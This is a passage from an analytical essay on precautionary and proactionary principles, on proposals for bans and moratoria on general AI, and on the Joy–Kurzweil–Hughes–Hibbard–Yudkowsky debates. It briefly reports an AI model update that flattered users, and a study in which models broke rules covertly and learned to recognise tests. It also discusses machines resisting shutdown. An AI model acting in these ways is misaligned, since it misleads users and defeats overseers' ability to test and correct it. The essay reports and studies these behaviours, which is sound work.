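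Wildavsky's theory doesn't really conflict with Bostrom's claim. The rule of sacrifice is about the failure of parts of a system, so it doesn't cover a failure of the whole, such as an accident that kills everyone. As Short points out, backups protect a system only if the failure of one part doesn't bring down the others. Wildavsky wanted people to guard in advance against the most likely or most dangerous evils, and in his 1979 letter he said he would limit nuclear power if it looked likely to dominate the energy industry.

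His theory is less helpful in deciding what to do about general AI. Resilience fails if nobody survives, and his conditions for anticipation were not met either, because nobody in 2002 knew how such a machine would go wrong or what would prevent it. People can sometimes learn about a fatal danger without exposing themselves to it. Bostrom discusses the fear that particle accelerators might create a form of matter that destroys the planet. Cosmic rays already cause collisions at much higher energy densities, which suggests that accelerators are safe, although Bostrom notes that some factor other than energy density might matter. There is no such natural record for machines that improve themselves, so the available evidence comes from theory and from weaker machines.

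### The arithmetic of repeated gambles

Suppose each trial of a technology carries an independent 1 per cent chance of ruin, meaning a loss from which nobody can recover. The chance of avoiding ruin falls to about half after 69 trials and to about 37 per cent (0.99¹⁰⁰) after 100.

| Chance of ruin per trial | Chance of surviving 10 trials | 100 trials | 1,000 trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
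| 0.1% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 0.01% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

If people could recover from the accident, a 1 per cent risk would be much less worrying. They would have one accident in 100 trials on average, and could use what they learned from it to make the next trial safer.

The statistician and former trader Nassim Nicholas Taleb made this arithmetic the basis of a precautionary principle. In *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014) describe ruin as an "absorbing barrier", a point where the process stops for good. A small chance of ruin that is reasonable to take once seems equally reasonable the next time, so a society that keeps taking such chances will eventually be ruined. They conclude that policymakers should treat any genuine risk of total ruin as if it were inevitable.

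That conclusion is too strong, because the chance of ruin may fall as people learn. If it starts at 1 per cent and halves after every trial, the later risks add only about another 1 per cent, so the chance of surviving forever is about 98 per cent. But a trial that ends well may not teach people much. Even if the risk stayed at 1 per cent, there would be a 37 per cent chance of getting through 100 trials without disaster, and many people would then conclude that the technology was safe.

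The total risk also depends on the number of launches. If each launch of a superintelligence carries a 1 per cent risk, humanity has a 99 per cent chance of surviving one launch. If ten laboratories each launch a different one, the chance falls to about 90 per cent.

Taleb and colleagues apply their principle only where harm could spread through the whole system and never be undone. They don't apply it to small-scale nuclear power, because an accident would be local. They also reject the complaint that precaution would stop anyone from crossing the road, because a pedestrian's death doesn't spread and other people may learn from it. They write that "local failure serves as information for improvement", while global failure does not. This is very close to Wildavsky's rule of sacrifice, but it explicitly limits how much the experimenters may put at stake.

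### Is ruin infinitely bad?

Taleb and colleagues go further and argue that no finite benefit can outweigh even a tiny chance of permanent harm. They measure harm by how much is destroyed and for how long, so they treat permanent harm as infinite, and an infinite loss multiplied by any non-zero probability is still infinite.

But refusing a technology also carries some chance of extinction. If both options have an infinite expected harm, the calculation can't rank them, and the paralysis that Sunstein described returns. Taleb and colleagues reply that some risks are practically zero, because the Earth has survived trillions of natural variations over three billion years. Bostrom warns against this kind of inference. The record of survival is weaker evidence than it looks, because we would find ourselves on a planet where life had survived even if it had died out on most planets like ours.

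In *Nassim Taleb, The Precautionary Principle, and GMOs* (2014), the neurologist Steven Novella objected to zero tolerance for catastrophic risks. He imagined an experiment that could give the world cheap, clean fusion power but had a one-in-a-trillion chance of creating a black hole that would swallow the Earth. Novella would go ahead. With 8 billion people alive, the expected loss is less than a hundredth of a life. Counting every possible future life gives a far larger figure, but that calculation should also include any reduction in the chance of extinction from other causes. If fusion lowered that chance by more than one in a trillion, the experiment would make extinction less likely overall.

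The physicist Adrian Kent had taken a similar but more guarded position in his 2000 paper *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*. He accepted that a small chance of an enormous benefit could, in principle, offset a small chance of catastrophe, but added that a benefit could never justify calling the risk itself negligible.

Taleb and colleagues' main example is also doubtful. They argue that genetically modified crops can spread and cross with wild plants, so nobody can keep the damage local. Novella answered that invasive species are a greater danger than modified crops, and that even they don't destroy an ecosystem, which settles into a new balance. He also thought Taleb had left out the risks of growing the same food in other ways, which might need more land and pesticide. Taleb and colleagues call it "a deceitful strategy" to defend the crops by invoking famine,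 and compare this to urging people to play Russian roulette to escape poverty. That comparison assumes the crops could cause ruin, which is the point in dispute. The ruin argument applies much better to a machine that could take control of the world than to modified crops, but it still needs some evidence that the machine could do so.

### Cascio's reversibility principle

The futurist Jamais Cascio was dissatisfied with both the precautionary and the proactionary principle, and proposed a third rule in 2006. According to a blog post, *Cascio's Reversibility Principle* (2006), he wanted decisions about promising but possibly harmful technologies to have "a strong bias towards the ability to step back and reverse the decision". Under his rule, decision-makers should base their fears on science, but allow for unintended uses and interactions with existing systems. They should also count the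 benefits lost by holding back, and revisit the decision, whichever way it went, as evidence comes in.

Under Cascio's rule, genetic engineers should design organisms that people can remove from the environment if something goes wrong. A strain of soil bacterium that dies without a nutrient the farmer supplies would meet this test much better than an ordinary strain. Bostrom had listed similar precautions for nanomachines, such as making them depend on a chemical that doesn't exist in the wild.

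Whether work on general AI can be undone depends on its stage. Researchers can stop an experiment on an isolated computer and delete the program. They can't take back a design once they have published it, and no one can count on reversing the launch of a machine that copies itself and resists being switched off. Cascio's rule would therefore allow a lot of research, but would weigh heavily against launching such a machine until its makers could be confident of stopping it. The rule is more cautious than More's because opponents would not have to prove that the machine was dangerous. More's rule gives irreversible damage priority only when the probability of harm is significant.

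The makers can postpone the launch and go ahead next year, but the deaths during the delay cannot be undone. Cascio asks decision-makers to count lost benefits but doesn't explain how to weigh them against a risk to everybody, so his rule needs something like the comparison of extinction risks that Bostrom made in *Astronomical Waste*. His rule also works badly if a rival will launch anyway.

Cascio admitted that reversal might be impossible and that people might fail to predict the outcomes. He offered the principle as a guide to thinking rather than a formula. The blog post adds that companies will not willingly withdraw profitable products and armies do not give up weapons. The makers of AI may also not know when they have passed the point of no return.

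### Standing still can be irreversible too

Defenders of the proactionary principle reply that caution can also lead to permanent loss. More wrote that the risks of technological stagnation are "at least as real" as those of advance. In Breakthrough Institute's interview *The Rise of the Up-Wingers Part Two*, Fuller goes further and calls failing to change in a changing world a "formula for species extinction". He also says that proactionary people think of compensation for damages where precautionary people see irreversible loss. Compensation cannot address a harm that kills everyone, however, because nobody would be left to receive it.

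Alan Forrester, a follower of the physicist David Deutsch, gives a better version of the reply in *Criticising Taleb's Precautionary Principle Paper* (2019). He argues that precaution assumes what we already know and do is basically safe, when it may contain mistakes that could destroy civilisation. Nature isn't safe either, since the Black Death killed 30 to 60 per cent of Europeans. Forrester thinks our best protection is to get faster at finding and solving problems.

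Bostrom estimated that a body at least one kilometre wide hits the Earth about once every 500,000 years, and that a body would probably have to be larger than that to kill everyone. The risk of extinction from an impact is therefore below 1 in 5,000 per century, so a twenty-year halt to AI research would add very little risk of this kind. Forrester's argument is stronger for dangers that people create, because nuclear arsenals and knowledge of how to engineer viruses would remain during a halt.

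Two of Bostrom's "crunches", the existential disasters that humanity survives, involve stagnation. In "technological arrest", the technical difficulties prove too great to overcome. In the other, a misguided world government or some other rigid social order stops progress, perhaps with the help of advanced surveillance. A permanent ban is closer to the second case.

Bostrom thought a crunch much less likely than sudden extinction and didn't want it to dominate people's thinking. He said it would deserve a closer look if technological development slowed substantially. He also noted that, from the standpoint of people now alive, even a smooth transition eighty years from now could count as an existential disaster.

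The argument from stagnation is therefore strongest against a halt that nobody could ever lift. A halt is more reversible than a launch if it preserves the research and can end when circumstances change. But a government powerful enough to enforce a halt everywhere might also be able to keep it in place indefinitely.

### Correcting AI after release

Companies now develop AI largely by trial and error, releasing models and correcting faults as they appear. In April 2025, OpenAI updated the model behind ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users and agreed with them far too readily. The company's measurements before release had looked good, though some testers had felt that something was slightly off. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. Kelly's method worked well here because the fault became obvious in mass use, did limited damage and was easy to correct, since the model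 ran on OpenAI's own computers. When a company publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, anyone can keep a copy, so the company can't fully withdraw the model.

Correcting a fault also depends on detecting it. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), researchers from OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, trained models not to break rules covertly. In one model, o3, the rate of covert rule-breaking across their tests fell from 13 per cent to 0.4 per cent. But the trained models also recognised more often that they were being tested, and the researchers found evidence that this explained part of the improvement. The *International AI Safety Report*, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs, warned in February 2026 that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous abilities could go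 unnoticed before release.

The researchers discovered the problem in models that were too weak to do irreparable damage, which is the kind of survivable error that Wildavsky thought people should learn from. But the results also suggest that a more capable system could behave well during every trial and badly afterwards, so a long run of successful trials would give its developers very little evidence that it was safe.

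## Relinquishment, moratorium and regulation

When successful trials can't show that a technology is safe, people who fear it may want to restrain it. Writers in the 2000s often did not distinguish between the several ways of doing this. Berube's *Decision Ethics and Emergent Technologies* (2012) used "regulation" for everything from an outright ban to a rule that officials enforce only after a complaint. It helps to ask which stage of the work stops and what would allow it to resume.

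Giving up a line of knowledge means that scientists stop trying to find something out. Giving up development means that nobody makes a thing, even if people know how. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, for example, forbids states to develop germ weapons but lets them study germs to make vaccines. A ban on deployment lets people build and test a thing but not sell or release it. A moratorium can stop work at any of these stages, but only until a stated date or until a stated condition is met. Regulation lets the work continue if the people doing it follow rules on such things as licences, inspections and tests.

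| Form of restraint | The invented soil bacterium | General AI |
|---|---|---|
| Giving up a line of knowledge | Nobody studies how genes move between soil species | Nobody studies how a program could improve its own design |
| Giving up development | Nobody engineers the strain | Nobody tries to build a general AI |
| Ban on deployment | The strain stays in the greenhouse | The machine stays on an isolated computer |
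| Moratorium | No release until ecologists finish a three-year trial | No launch until the makers pass an agreed test |
| Regulation | Farmers need a licence and leave bare strips around their fields | Laboratories need a licence and admit inspectors |

Bill Joy's word "relinquishment" covers giving up knowledge as well as giving up development.

### Joy's argument

Joy had written much of the Berkeley version of the Unix operating system and co-founded Sun Microsystems, so it was hard to dismiss him as an enemy of computers. In 1998 he met Kurzweil in a hotel bar and read part of Kurzweil's next book, in which people achieve near immortality by merging with machines. He thought Kurzweil was understating the danger. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000) argued roughly as follows.

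1. Engineered organisms, nanomachines and intelligent robots can copy themselves, so a single accident or attack can keep growing. A bomb explodes only once.
2. Individuals and small groups will be able to make these things. Nuclear weapons need rare materials and, at least at first, closely guarded information, but here knowledge alone is enough.
3. No defence will be ready in time, and developing the defences would be at least as dangerous as the technologies they are meant to stop.
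4. The only realistic course is therefore to limit development of the most dangerous technologies, "by limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge".

The argument fits nanotechnology best. Drexler had proposed a shield of defensive nanomachines that would act as a kind of immune system for the living world. Joy replied that the shield might attack the living world itself, as an immune system sometimes attacks the body. Joy gave shields against robots and engineered germs only a couple of sentences, saying that they face similar difficulties.

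Joy's fear of robots is also different, because he worried that they would outcompete people. He expected computers in 2030 to be a million times as powerful as the personal computers of 2000, which he thought would be enough for human-level machines. He quotes the roboticist Hans Moravec, who compared people to the marsupials of South America, nearly all of which died out after better-adapted mammals arrived from the north. A superior competitor would be dangerous even if only three large companies could build it, so the case against AI barely depends on the second premise.

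The second premise also makes the conclusion harder to carry out, because inspectors have no large plant to look for if a small group needs only knowledge. Joy saw this difficulty and called for inspection on "an unprecedented scale", in cyberspace as well as in laboratories. He also called for an ethical oath under which scientists would report violations even if they would suffer greatly for it. He accepted that people would lose some privacy and that companies would resist opening their secrets to inspectors.

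Joy's main precedent was the American decision to give up biological weapons without waiting for other countries. The reasoning was that such weapons would be expensive to invent but easy for others to copy, so the United States would be safer if it never perfected them. However, the Soviet Union signed the 1972 convention, which had no inspectors, and then secretly expanded its programme. Germ weapons also had no commercial market, whereas Joy expected companies to make enormous profits from genetics, nanotechnology and robotics.

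Joy never lists what he would give up. He does not want to abandon genetic engineering altogether, because he thinks rice with added vitamin A is probably a good thing, and he names no particular line of AI research. A government that took his advice might have had to stop a large part of computer science.

His essay comes close to the precautionary principle, without mentioning it, when he asks whether people should "proceed with great caution" if extinction is even a possible outcome. Mostly, though, he relies on a judgement that disaster is likely. He cites the philosopher John Leslie's estimate of at least a 30 per cent risk of human extinction, and says his career trying to make software reliable taught him that engineers overestimate their own designs.

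### Kurzweil's narrower version

More answered Joy in *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future*, published on the Extropy Institute's website in May 2000, four years before he wrote the proactionary principle. He called relinquishment a "utopian fantasy" that would become a "frightening dystopia" if governments enforced it. He pointed out that governments had failed to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, which are comparatively easy to detect. But he spoke well of Kurzweil's "fine-grained" relinquishment, so he didn't reject every kind of restraint.

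That October, Kurzweil (2000) argued in *Promise and Peril* that the technologies Joy feared were inevitable, and recommended ethical guidelines and responsible oversight. Berube distrusts arguments from inevitability because people mostly use them to cut off discussion. Kurzweil gave a fuller answer in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), writing that giving up whole fields would prolong suffering that the technologies could relieve, and would drive the work underground, where its most dangerous uses would probably prevail. Fine-grained relinquishment means giving up particular designs while the rest of the field continues.

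Kurzweil's examples come mostly from the Foresight Institute's guidelines for nanotechnology. Engineers would not build machines that can copy themselves in the wild, and any machine that does copy itself would need outside instructions each time, so that it could not multiply if it escaped. He thought such rules would probably prevent accidents but not deliberate attacks, since a determined enemy could remove the protections, as people had done with copy protection on music files.

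Kurzweil relied on defence against attackers, and he had urged Congress to spend tens of billions of dollars a year on it. The most urgent part was medicine against engineered viruses, with an immune system of nanomachines to come later. He answered Joy's objection by saying that nobody would give up their own immune system just because immune systems sometimes attack the body. This is a fair reply to the claim that such a shield would be worse than nothing, but it doesn't show that anyone could build a safe one. In an imaginary conversation in the book, Charles Darwin asks what happens if a hacker turns the defensive machines into attackers, and Kurzweil's character replies only that people will have to be careful.

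Kurzweil also accepted some moratoria if they were temporary and had a clear target. In 1974 biologists suspended certain gene-splicing experiments, then resumed most of them after agreeing on safety rules at a conference in Asilomar, California, the following year. He was less happy with transplant surgeons' moratorium on using animal organs. The surgeons feared that viruses dormant in pigs or baboons might spread among people, but patients with failing hearts and kidneys were dying while waiting for transplants.

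Kurzweil's barriers against runaway nanomachines work because the machines are stupid, but a general AI could find a way around them. He concedes that there is no absolute protection against such an AI. He advises continuing to develop technology in small steps in an open market, and strengthening tolerance and liberty in society now, in the hope that machines which grow out of that society will share its values. He admits that this advice is vague. The book contains no fine-grained relinquishment for AI, since Kurzweil doesn't identify any design that AI researchers should refuse to build.

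Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, argued in *Review of The Singularity is Near by Ray Kurzweil* (2005) that the book gave detailed defences against germs and nanomachines but treated AI inadequately. Kurzweil later acknowledged in *The Promise and Peril of AI* (2024) that an AI general enough to defeat an attack could also carry one out.

Kurzweil says that people interpret the precautionary principle in competing ways, and he recommends More's proactionary principle because it balances the risks of acting against those of not acting. But he also agrees with Bostrom that people cannot rely on trial and error with existential risks and need the greatest possible confidence in their safeguards. This is hard to reconcile with his advice to let the market judge each step in AI development, which is a form of trial and error. The two views are compatible only if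 AI improves gradually enough that people survive every mistake.

### Strong public control without a ban

James Hughes, a sociologist at Trinity College in Connecticut, is a transhumanist who wanted much more government than Kurzweil did. He calls his position democratic transhumanism. By the time he wrote *Global Technology Regulation and Potentially Apocalyptic Technological Threats* (Hughes, 2007), he had argued for regulation over relinquishment since 2001. The paper agrees with Joy that the dangers are real and that people should take even a slight chance of such a large catastrophe seriously. But Hughes rejects relinquishment as the remedy because he thinks that bans "cannot and will not be implemented".

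Hughes gives several reasons against relinquishment. Governments have never managed to prohibit a technology completely when it also had peaceful uses, as nuclear power does. Countries that obeyed a ban would lose the research they need to defend themselves against those that cheated. The technologies that Joy would give up might also protect people from new diseases, climate change or an asteroid, so Hughes suggests that, over several decades, giving them up might endanger human survival more than continuing to develop them.

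Hughes wants international agencies that can inspect laboratories, backed by penalties that range from economic sanctions to military force. He would register DNA-printing machines and fit them with locators, and tax companies to pay for safety research. He doesn't think industry can regulate itself. He admits that inspection would be harder for AI, because the idea of a "facility" is "completely irrelevant" when research can happen on any computer. He proposes watching the world's networks for signs of independent machine intelligence, building on the groups that already hunt for computer viruses.

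Here he misjudged how the field would develop. Companies now train the leading AI models in enormous data centres, which inspectors could find fairly easily, although anyone who gets a copy of a finished model can run it on far less equipment.

Hughes's objection to bans also applies to his own plan. The United States and Russia refused to let inspectors go anywhere at any time under their nuclear treaties of the early 1990s, and in 2001 the American government rejected inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention, partly to protect company secrets. Hughes writes that it left the convention, but it abandoned only the talks on inspection. He concedes that powerful world agencies may sound as quixotic as giving up the technologies. His plan has one advantage over Joy's, because a country that accepts inspection keeps the technology's benefits. The International Atomic Energy Agency has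 had mixed success with the same bargain.

Hibbard had proposed something similar for AI alone on Yudkowsky's SL4 mailing list. *SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis* (Hibbard, 2003) described three possible policies: prohibit AI, as Joy wanted; allow it without regulation, which Hibbard said was the view of the Singularity Institute and most members of the list; or allow it and regulate it. He thought prohibition was technically impossible and politically unlikely, and that without regulation somebody would almost certainly build an unsafe AI, because rich institutions would have selfish reasons to cut corners.

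Hibbard proposed that regulators make designers prove their systems were safe. Like the Wingspread statement, his proposal put the burden of proof on the designers, but it did not include a ban. Critics on the list objected that the rules would slow down honest projects and let dishonest ones win. Hibbard answered that a secret project would have to hide its computers and staff, while a government could spend far more than any outlaw. He did not want to regulate the research of 2003, because he thought real machine intelligence was decades away and rules would only get in the way of experiments.

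He expected years or even decades to pass between the first intelligent machines and ones far beyond human ability. His plan depends on this interval, which would give the public time to become alarmed and politicians time to act. If the change took a few weeks, as some members of the list thought possible, a regulator who waited for signs of real intelligence would start too late.

### A moratorium with a target

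The ETC Group, a campaigning organisation based in Canada, asked for something much more specific than Joy did. The main demand in its report *The Big Down* (2003) was an immediate moratorium on commercial production of new nanomaterials while governments assessed their effects on health, society and the environment. The group's *Size Matters!* (2003) reported that companies were already selling sunscreens containing nanoparticles, that regulators did not retest a material when a company made it at a smaller scale, and that nanotubes had damaged the lungs of mice in two recent studies.

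Critics still found the target too broad. BioEd Online's *Damning all nanomaterials would be damned silly* pointed out that car exhaust is full of nanoparticles and that some nanoparticles are natural. According to Nanotechnology Now, the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, a research group, warned that a complete halt would push the work underground. It accepted a version of the precautionary principle and thought people could apply it without halting nanotechnology.

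The ETC Group wanted stricter treatment for Drexler's kind of nanotechnology, which it said must not proceed "even in the laboratory" without "broad societal understanding and assessment". A government would find it much harder to tell when this condition had been met than when a sunscreen had been tested, because the machines did not exist. This part of the campaign most resembled a halt to general AI.

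### Clarke's dilemma

The ETC Group based its demands on the precautionary principle. In *Future Technologies, Dystopic Futures and the Precautionary Principle* (2005), the philosopher Steve Clarke examines whether the principle can support such halts in nanotechnology, AI and genetic engineering, and concludes that it cannot. Versions strong enough to justify major restrictions give contradictory advice, as Sunstein and the philosopher Neil Manson had argued before him. Weaker versions avoid the contradiction but don't seem strong enough to justify the restrictions.

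A rule against anything that could conceivably end humanity forbids both AI research and a halt to it. The Rio Declaration avoids this contradiction, but a government that relies on it still needs some other reason to think that the benefits of a halt outweigh its drawbacks.

Clarke's argument is a good one against anyone who would justify a ban by the mere possibility of disaster. But some versions of the principle fall between his two kinds. Suppose the best estimates put the chance of extinction at 2 per cent from general AI and 0.01 per cent from a halt. A rule against anything with more than a 1 per cent chance of ending humanity would forbid the research and allow the halt. Such a rule is strong and consistent, as Steel later recommended. In 2005, though, any such estimates would have been guesses, and someone with good estimates could compare the two risks directly and would hardly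 need the principle.

The weak versions are also more useful than Clarke suggests, since a government that already has good reasons for a restriction can cite the Rio Declaration when an industry asks it to wait for proof.

Clarke says that people who want to halt such research typically invoke the precautionary principle. Joy didn't, so refuting the principle doesn't refute his argument. The principle later became more closely connected with AI. In a 2016 essay for IEET, the think tank that Hughes directed, Fuller wrote that talk of existential risk had led some observers to ask whether it would be better to stop AI research altogether. He thought this had given the precautionary principle "a new lease on life".

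### What the principles imply for general AI

Around 2005 a few writers took the danger of general AI seriously, most experts did not, and nobody had a reliable estimate of its probability. If officials had applied the Rio Declaration, the Wingspread Statement and More's principle to AI on that evidence, the implications for each form of restraint would have been as follows.

| Form of restraint | Rio | Wingspread | More |
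|---|---|---|---|
| Giving up a line of knowledge | Hard to justify as cost-effective, since nobody knows which line matters | One possible precaution among many | Hardest to justify, since it is the broadest restriction |
| Giving up development | Possible if no cheaper measure would work | Likely, if building the machine is itself dangerous and its makers can't make their case | Only if opponents show a significant chance of severe harm |
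| Ban on deployment | Easier to justify, since a launch may be irreversible | Likely until the makers make their case | Same burden on opponents, but irreversible harm gets priority |
| Moratorium | Easier to justify than a permanent ban | Ends when the makers make their case | Same burden, but fits his demand for a date of review |
| Regulation | Easiest to justify | The least that it would ask for | Acceptable if proportionate |

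None of the three requires anyone to give up the study of machine intelligence, and none forbids every restriction. They disagree mainly about launching a finished machine whose safety is in doubt. Under the Wingspread statement its makers would have to wait, while under More's principle the burden of proof would fall on their opponents, who would know the machine less well. More's independent experts could make up for that lack of knowledge only if they had access to the machine.

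A ban on launches alone would come too late if the machine could escape during testing, so a restriction might have to cover development. More's principle allows this because it lets officials restrict whatever stage carries the risk. But opponents would have to show the danger before the machine existed, using theory and weaker systems, and in 2005 there was very little of either.

A moratorium on development would forgo fewer benefits than a permanent ban, and Bostrom's reasoning about delay suggests that even a long one could be worthwhile. But it would need a condition for ending it. The biologists of 1974 could agree on sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria because they knew roughly what they had to contain. Anyone proposing a moratorium on general AI in 2005 would have had to specify a test for Friendly AI, and no one had devised one.

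## The argument that a ban on general AI could not hold

Yudkowsky's deeper objection to a halt, beyond the lack of a test, was that nobody could prevent general AI from arriving, and that a failed attempt to do so would leave the world in more danger. He made this argument in *Creating Friendly AI*, which came out in June 2001, fourteen months after Joy's essay. The document is nearly 300 pages long and mostly explains how to design a benevolent machine. The policy argument takes up about a dozen pages towards the end.

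### The four premises

Yudkowsky distinguished AI from technologies such as human cloning. Opponents of cloning can be content if it stays rare, and he thought a strong backlash might keep it secret, expensive and confined to a few countries. He called AI and nanotechnology "catalytic" because a single success anywhere could change the whole world, so opponents would have to stop anyone from ever succeeding. His argument against trying to do this has four premises.

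1. No "we" exists that could give up AI. Joy kept writing that "we" must relinquish dangerous technologies, but humanity doesn't decide things as one body. At most, the United States and most other countries might adopt a policy against AI.
2. Computing keeps getting cheaper. The chip industry would carry on during a ban, so AI would come within reach of countries that ignored the ban, then of smaller groups, then of a lone hacker. In the end somebody might create one by accident.
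3. A ban hands the lead to the least careful. Once law-abiding researchers stop, the most advanced project will probably belong to a rogue state or a fringe group that cares less about Friendliness.
4. Lawmakers would enforce unworkable rules. They would choose the ones that sound most reassuring, which would not make a machine safe.

Yudkowsky wrote that anyone who could organise humanity's retreat from AI could more easily end world hunger. As a test case, he asked to see the whole planet give up nuclear weapons first, since they have few or no civilian uses. The comparison is unfair in one respect, because nuclear disarmament requires owners to give up weapons they already have, whereas a ban in 2001 would have required people not to build a machine that nobody had. Governments have done better at preventing countries from building nuclear weapons, since only nine have them and many more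 could build them. But if a single general AI could destroy humanity, a ban that nine countries ignored would be no use.

Cheaper computing matters to the argument because computing power can replace insight. Only a genius could build a general AI with little computing power, but a merely competent programmer could do it with a great deal, perhaps by breeding programs through trial and selection without understanding the result. Yudkowsky thought that extra hardware couldn't supply the understanding needed to make the AI Friendly. So at first anyone clever enough to build an AI would also be clever enough to make it Friendly, but later some people could build one without being able to make it Friendly.

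Suppose we could score insight out of 100, and making an AI Friendly took a score of 80. Building any AI takes 95 this year, and that figure falls by 5 points a year as computers improve. The best open project scores 85, so it builds an AI in two years and has enough insight to make it Friendly. Now suppose a ban closes that project, and the best underground project scores 70. That project builds an AI in five years. The ban delays AI by three years but makes the outcome worse, because the underground project is 10 points short of the insight needed to make its AI Friendly.

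The example assumes that nobody makes Friendliness easier in the meantime. Yudkowsky distinguished the insight needed to invent a theory of Friendliness from the insight needed to apply one. If researchers spent the five years producing a theory that someone with a score of 70 could apply, the ban would have helped. He expected the opposite, because he thought a political movement strong enough to outlaw AI would also cripple academic work on Friendly AI and drive every project out of public view. That prediction might not hold, since a government could exempt safety research from the ban.

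He also conceded that careless projects might win even without a ban. While computing power was scarce, he expected Friendliness to take less than a tenth of the programming effort, so careful projects wouldn't fall far behind. Once computing power was abundant, a project that skipped the safety work would finish first. He thought humanity might survive with ten leading projects, but not with a hundred.

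Yudkowsky's argument about lawmakers concerned regulation more than prohibition. He expected the most advanced projects to have the brightest researchers, and a committee to impose whatever it found plausible. Every proposal he had heard was for some "unbreakable" feature, usually modelled on the novelist Isaac Asimov's fictional laws to stop robots from harming people. He thought such rules were meant to restrain a hostile machine, when the real task was to build one that did not want to do harm. In his view, a review board would help only if some leading project was less competent than the board, and it might do more damage by interfering with the others.

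Enforcement was a further problem. The Foresight Institute wanted engineers to encrypt the blueprint inside a self-copying nanomachine so that any copying error would scramble it, which an inspector can check fairly easily. But Yudkowsky compared a law requiring Friendliness to one requiring well-organised code, because programmers who don't grasp the idea will write code that only looks well organised. He preferred informal pressure from people who understood the problem.

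This is a strong argument against writing a safety standard in 2001. It is a much weaker argument against a ban, because an inspector enforcing a ban only has to find out whether somebody is building a general AI, not whether it would be Friendly. The case against a ban therefore depends on the other three premises.

### "Until we're ready"

Six weeks before he published *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky argued by email about halting work on general AI with Eugen Leitl, who wrote from an academic address in Munich. Leitl expected AIs to be powerful, grow exponentially and have purposes of their own, and he thought this would make them dangerous whatever those purposes were. He asked whether Yudkowsky's side habitually let their children play Russian roulette. He didn't claim to be certain of a catastrophe, but a non-negligible chance was enough for him. Leitl thought Joy was right about the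 danger, but he disliked the word "relinquishment" and preferred to "just hold the horses until we're ready."

Yudkowsky (2001) replied in *Re: Keeping AI at bay* that people who can't tolerate any existential risk end up choosing a larger one. He compared going ahead and accepting a 20 per cent risk with an option that has a 1 per cent chance of removing the risk and a 99 per cent chance of leading to a 60 per cent risk, because rogue groups would build AI or nanotechnology in secret. The average risk of the second option is 59.4 per cent (0.99 × 60), nearly three times as high. *Creating Friendly AI* gives a similar example, in which a 5 per cent chance of safety and a 95 per cent chance of a 90 per cent risk average to 85.5 per cent, again compared with 20 per cent.

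The arithmetic is right, but the result depends almost entirely on the 1 per cent. Yudkowsky didn't derive that number, or any of the others, from evidence. They illustrate how treating a 20 per cent risk and a 60 per cent risk as equally unacceptable can lead someone to the wrong choice. Anyone using them to argue against a ban has to ask how likely a ban must be to succeed before it is the better choice.

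If a ban succeeds with probability *p* and leaves no risk when it does, the average risk on Yudkowsky's figures is (1 − *p*) × 60 per cent. This equals the 20 per cent risk of going ahead when *p* is two-thirds, so a ban would need to succeed two times in three to break even. If the risk after a failed ban were 25 per cent, a ban would need to succeed only one time in five. In general, the break-even probability is 1 − (risk of going ahead ÷ risk after a failed ban).

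| Risk of going ahead | Risk after a failed ban | How likely the ban has to be to succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 90% | 78% |
| 20% | 60% | 67% |
| 20% | 25% | 20% |
| 50% | 60% | 17% |

If a failed ban left the risk at 20 per cent or lower, any chance of success would justify trying. Two people who agree about how hard a ban is to enforce can therefore still disagree about whether to attempt one, if they disagree about how much worse the outlaws would be.

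Leitl also wanted to wait until people were ready and then, presumably, go ahead, whereas the calculation assumed permanent abstinence. Success would therefore make a launch safer but would not end all risk. If waiting cut the risk of a launch to 5 per cent, the break-even chances of success would rise a little, from 67 to 73 per cent and from 20 to 25. But a delay is easier to achieve than permanent abstinence, so the actual chance of success would probably be higher too.

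Yudkowsky replied that Leitl was asking too much unless he could explain why slowing down would reduce the risk in at least as much detail as Yudkowsky had explained why it would increase it. This puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to slow down, as More's principle did three years later. Unlike More, Yudkowsky compared the chances of extinction with and without a slowdown, and never appealed to the inventor's freedom.

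### Hibbard names a rule

Hibbard, the Wisconsin computer scientist who wanted AI regulated, thought Yudkowsky was wrong to put his trust in researchers. In *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI* (Hibbard, May 2003), he argued that researchers would have the breakthrough ideas but wealthy organisations would own the machines. An organisation could hire researchers, buy their work or read it in a journal, and a government could seize it, as he said had happened with cryptography research in the 1970s. He expected the most powerful AIs to run on computers costing five billion dollars, not on the five-thousand-dollar ones on researchers' desks. Companies would give these AIs the goal of making profits, and governments would give them military and political goals. He believed that only a public movement, working through elected governments and an agency with the power to enforce rules,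 could make the owners protect everybody else.

Yudkowsky (2003), in *Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*, replied within a day that few people want to destroy the world on purpose, and that the danger comes from those who would do it by accident. He argued that someone who tried to build a machine devoted to profit would not end up ruling the world, because he would not understand enough to make it do even that. Fighting over an AI's values, he wrote, was "simply fighting over who gets to commit suicide". He admitted that he could not write guidelines that would keep a project safe unless its researchers already understood enough to have written them.

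Yudkowsky also listed six assumptions he thought Hibbard was making: that AIs are tools that amplify their users' goals, that their power depends on how much computing their owners buy, that they improve gradually and at roughly the same rate everywhere, that it is easy to give an AI a set of values, that officials can look at a design and tell whether it is safe, and that the public could usefully vote on the remaining choices. He rejected all six, but said that if they were true, he might regard the matter as ordinary politics.

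In the more than twenty years since, the power of AI models has depended heavily on the computing used to build them, and rival companies have tended to catch up with each other within months, as Hibbard's view would suggest. But as Yudkowsky expected, giving a model reliable values has turned out to be hard, and nobody can establish that a model is safe by inspecting its design.

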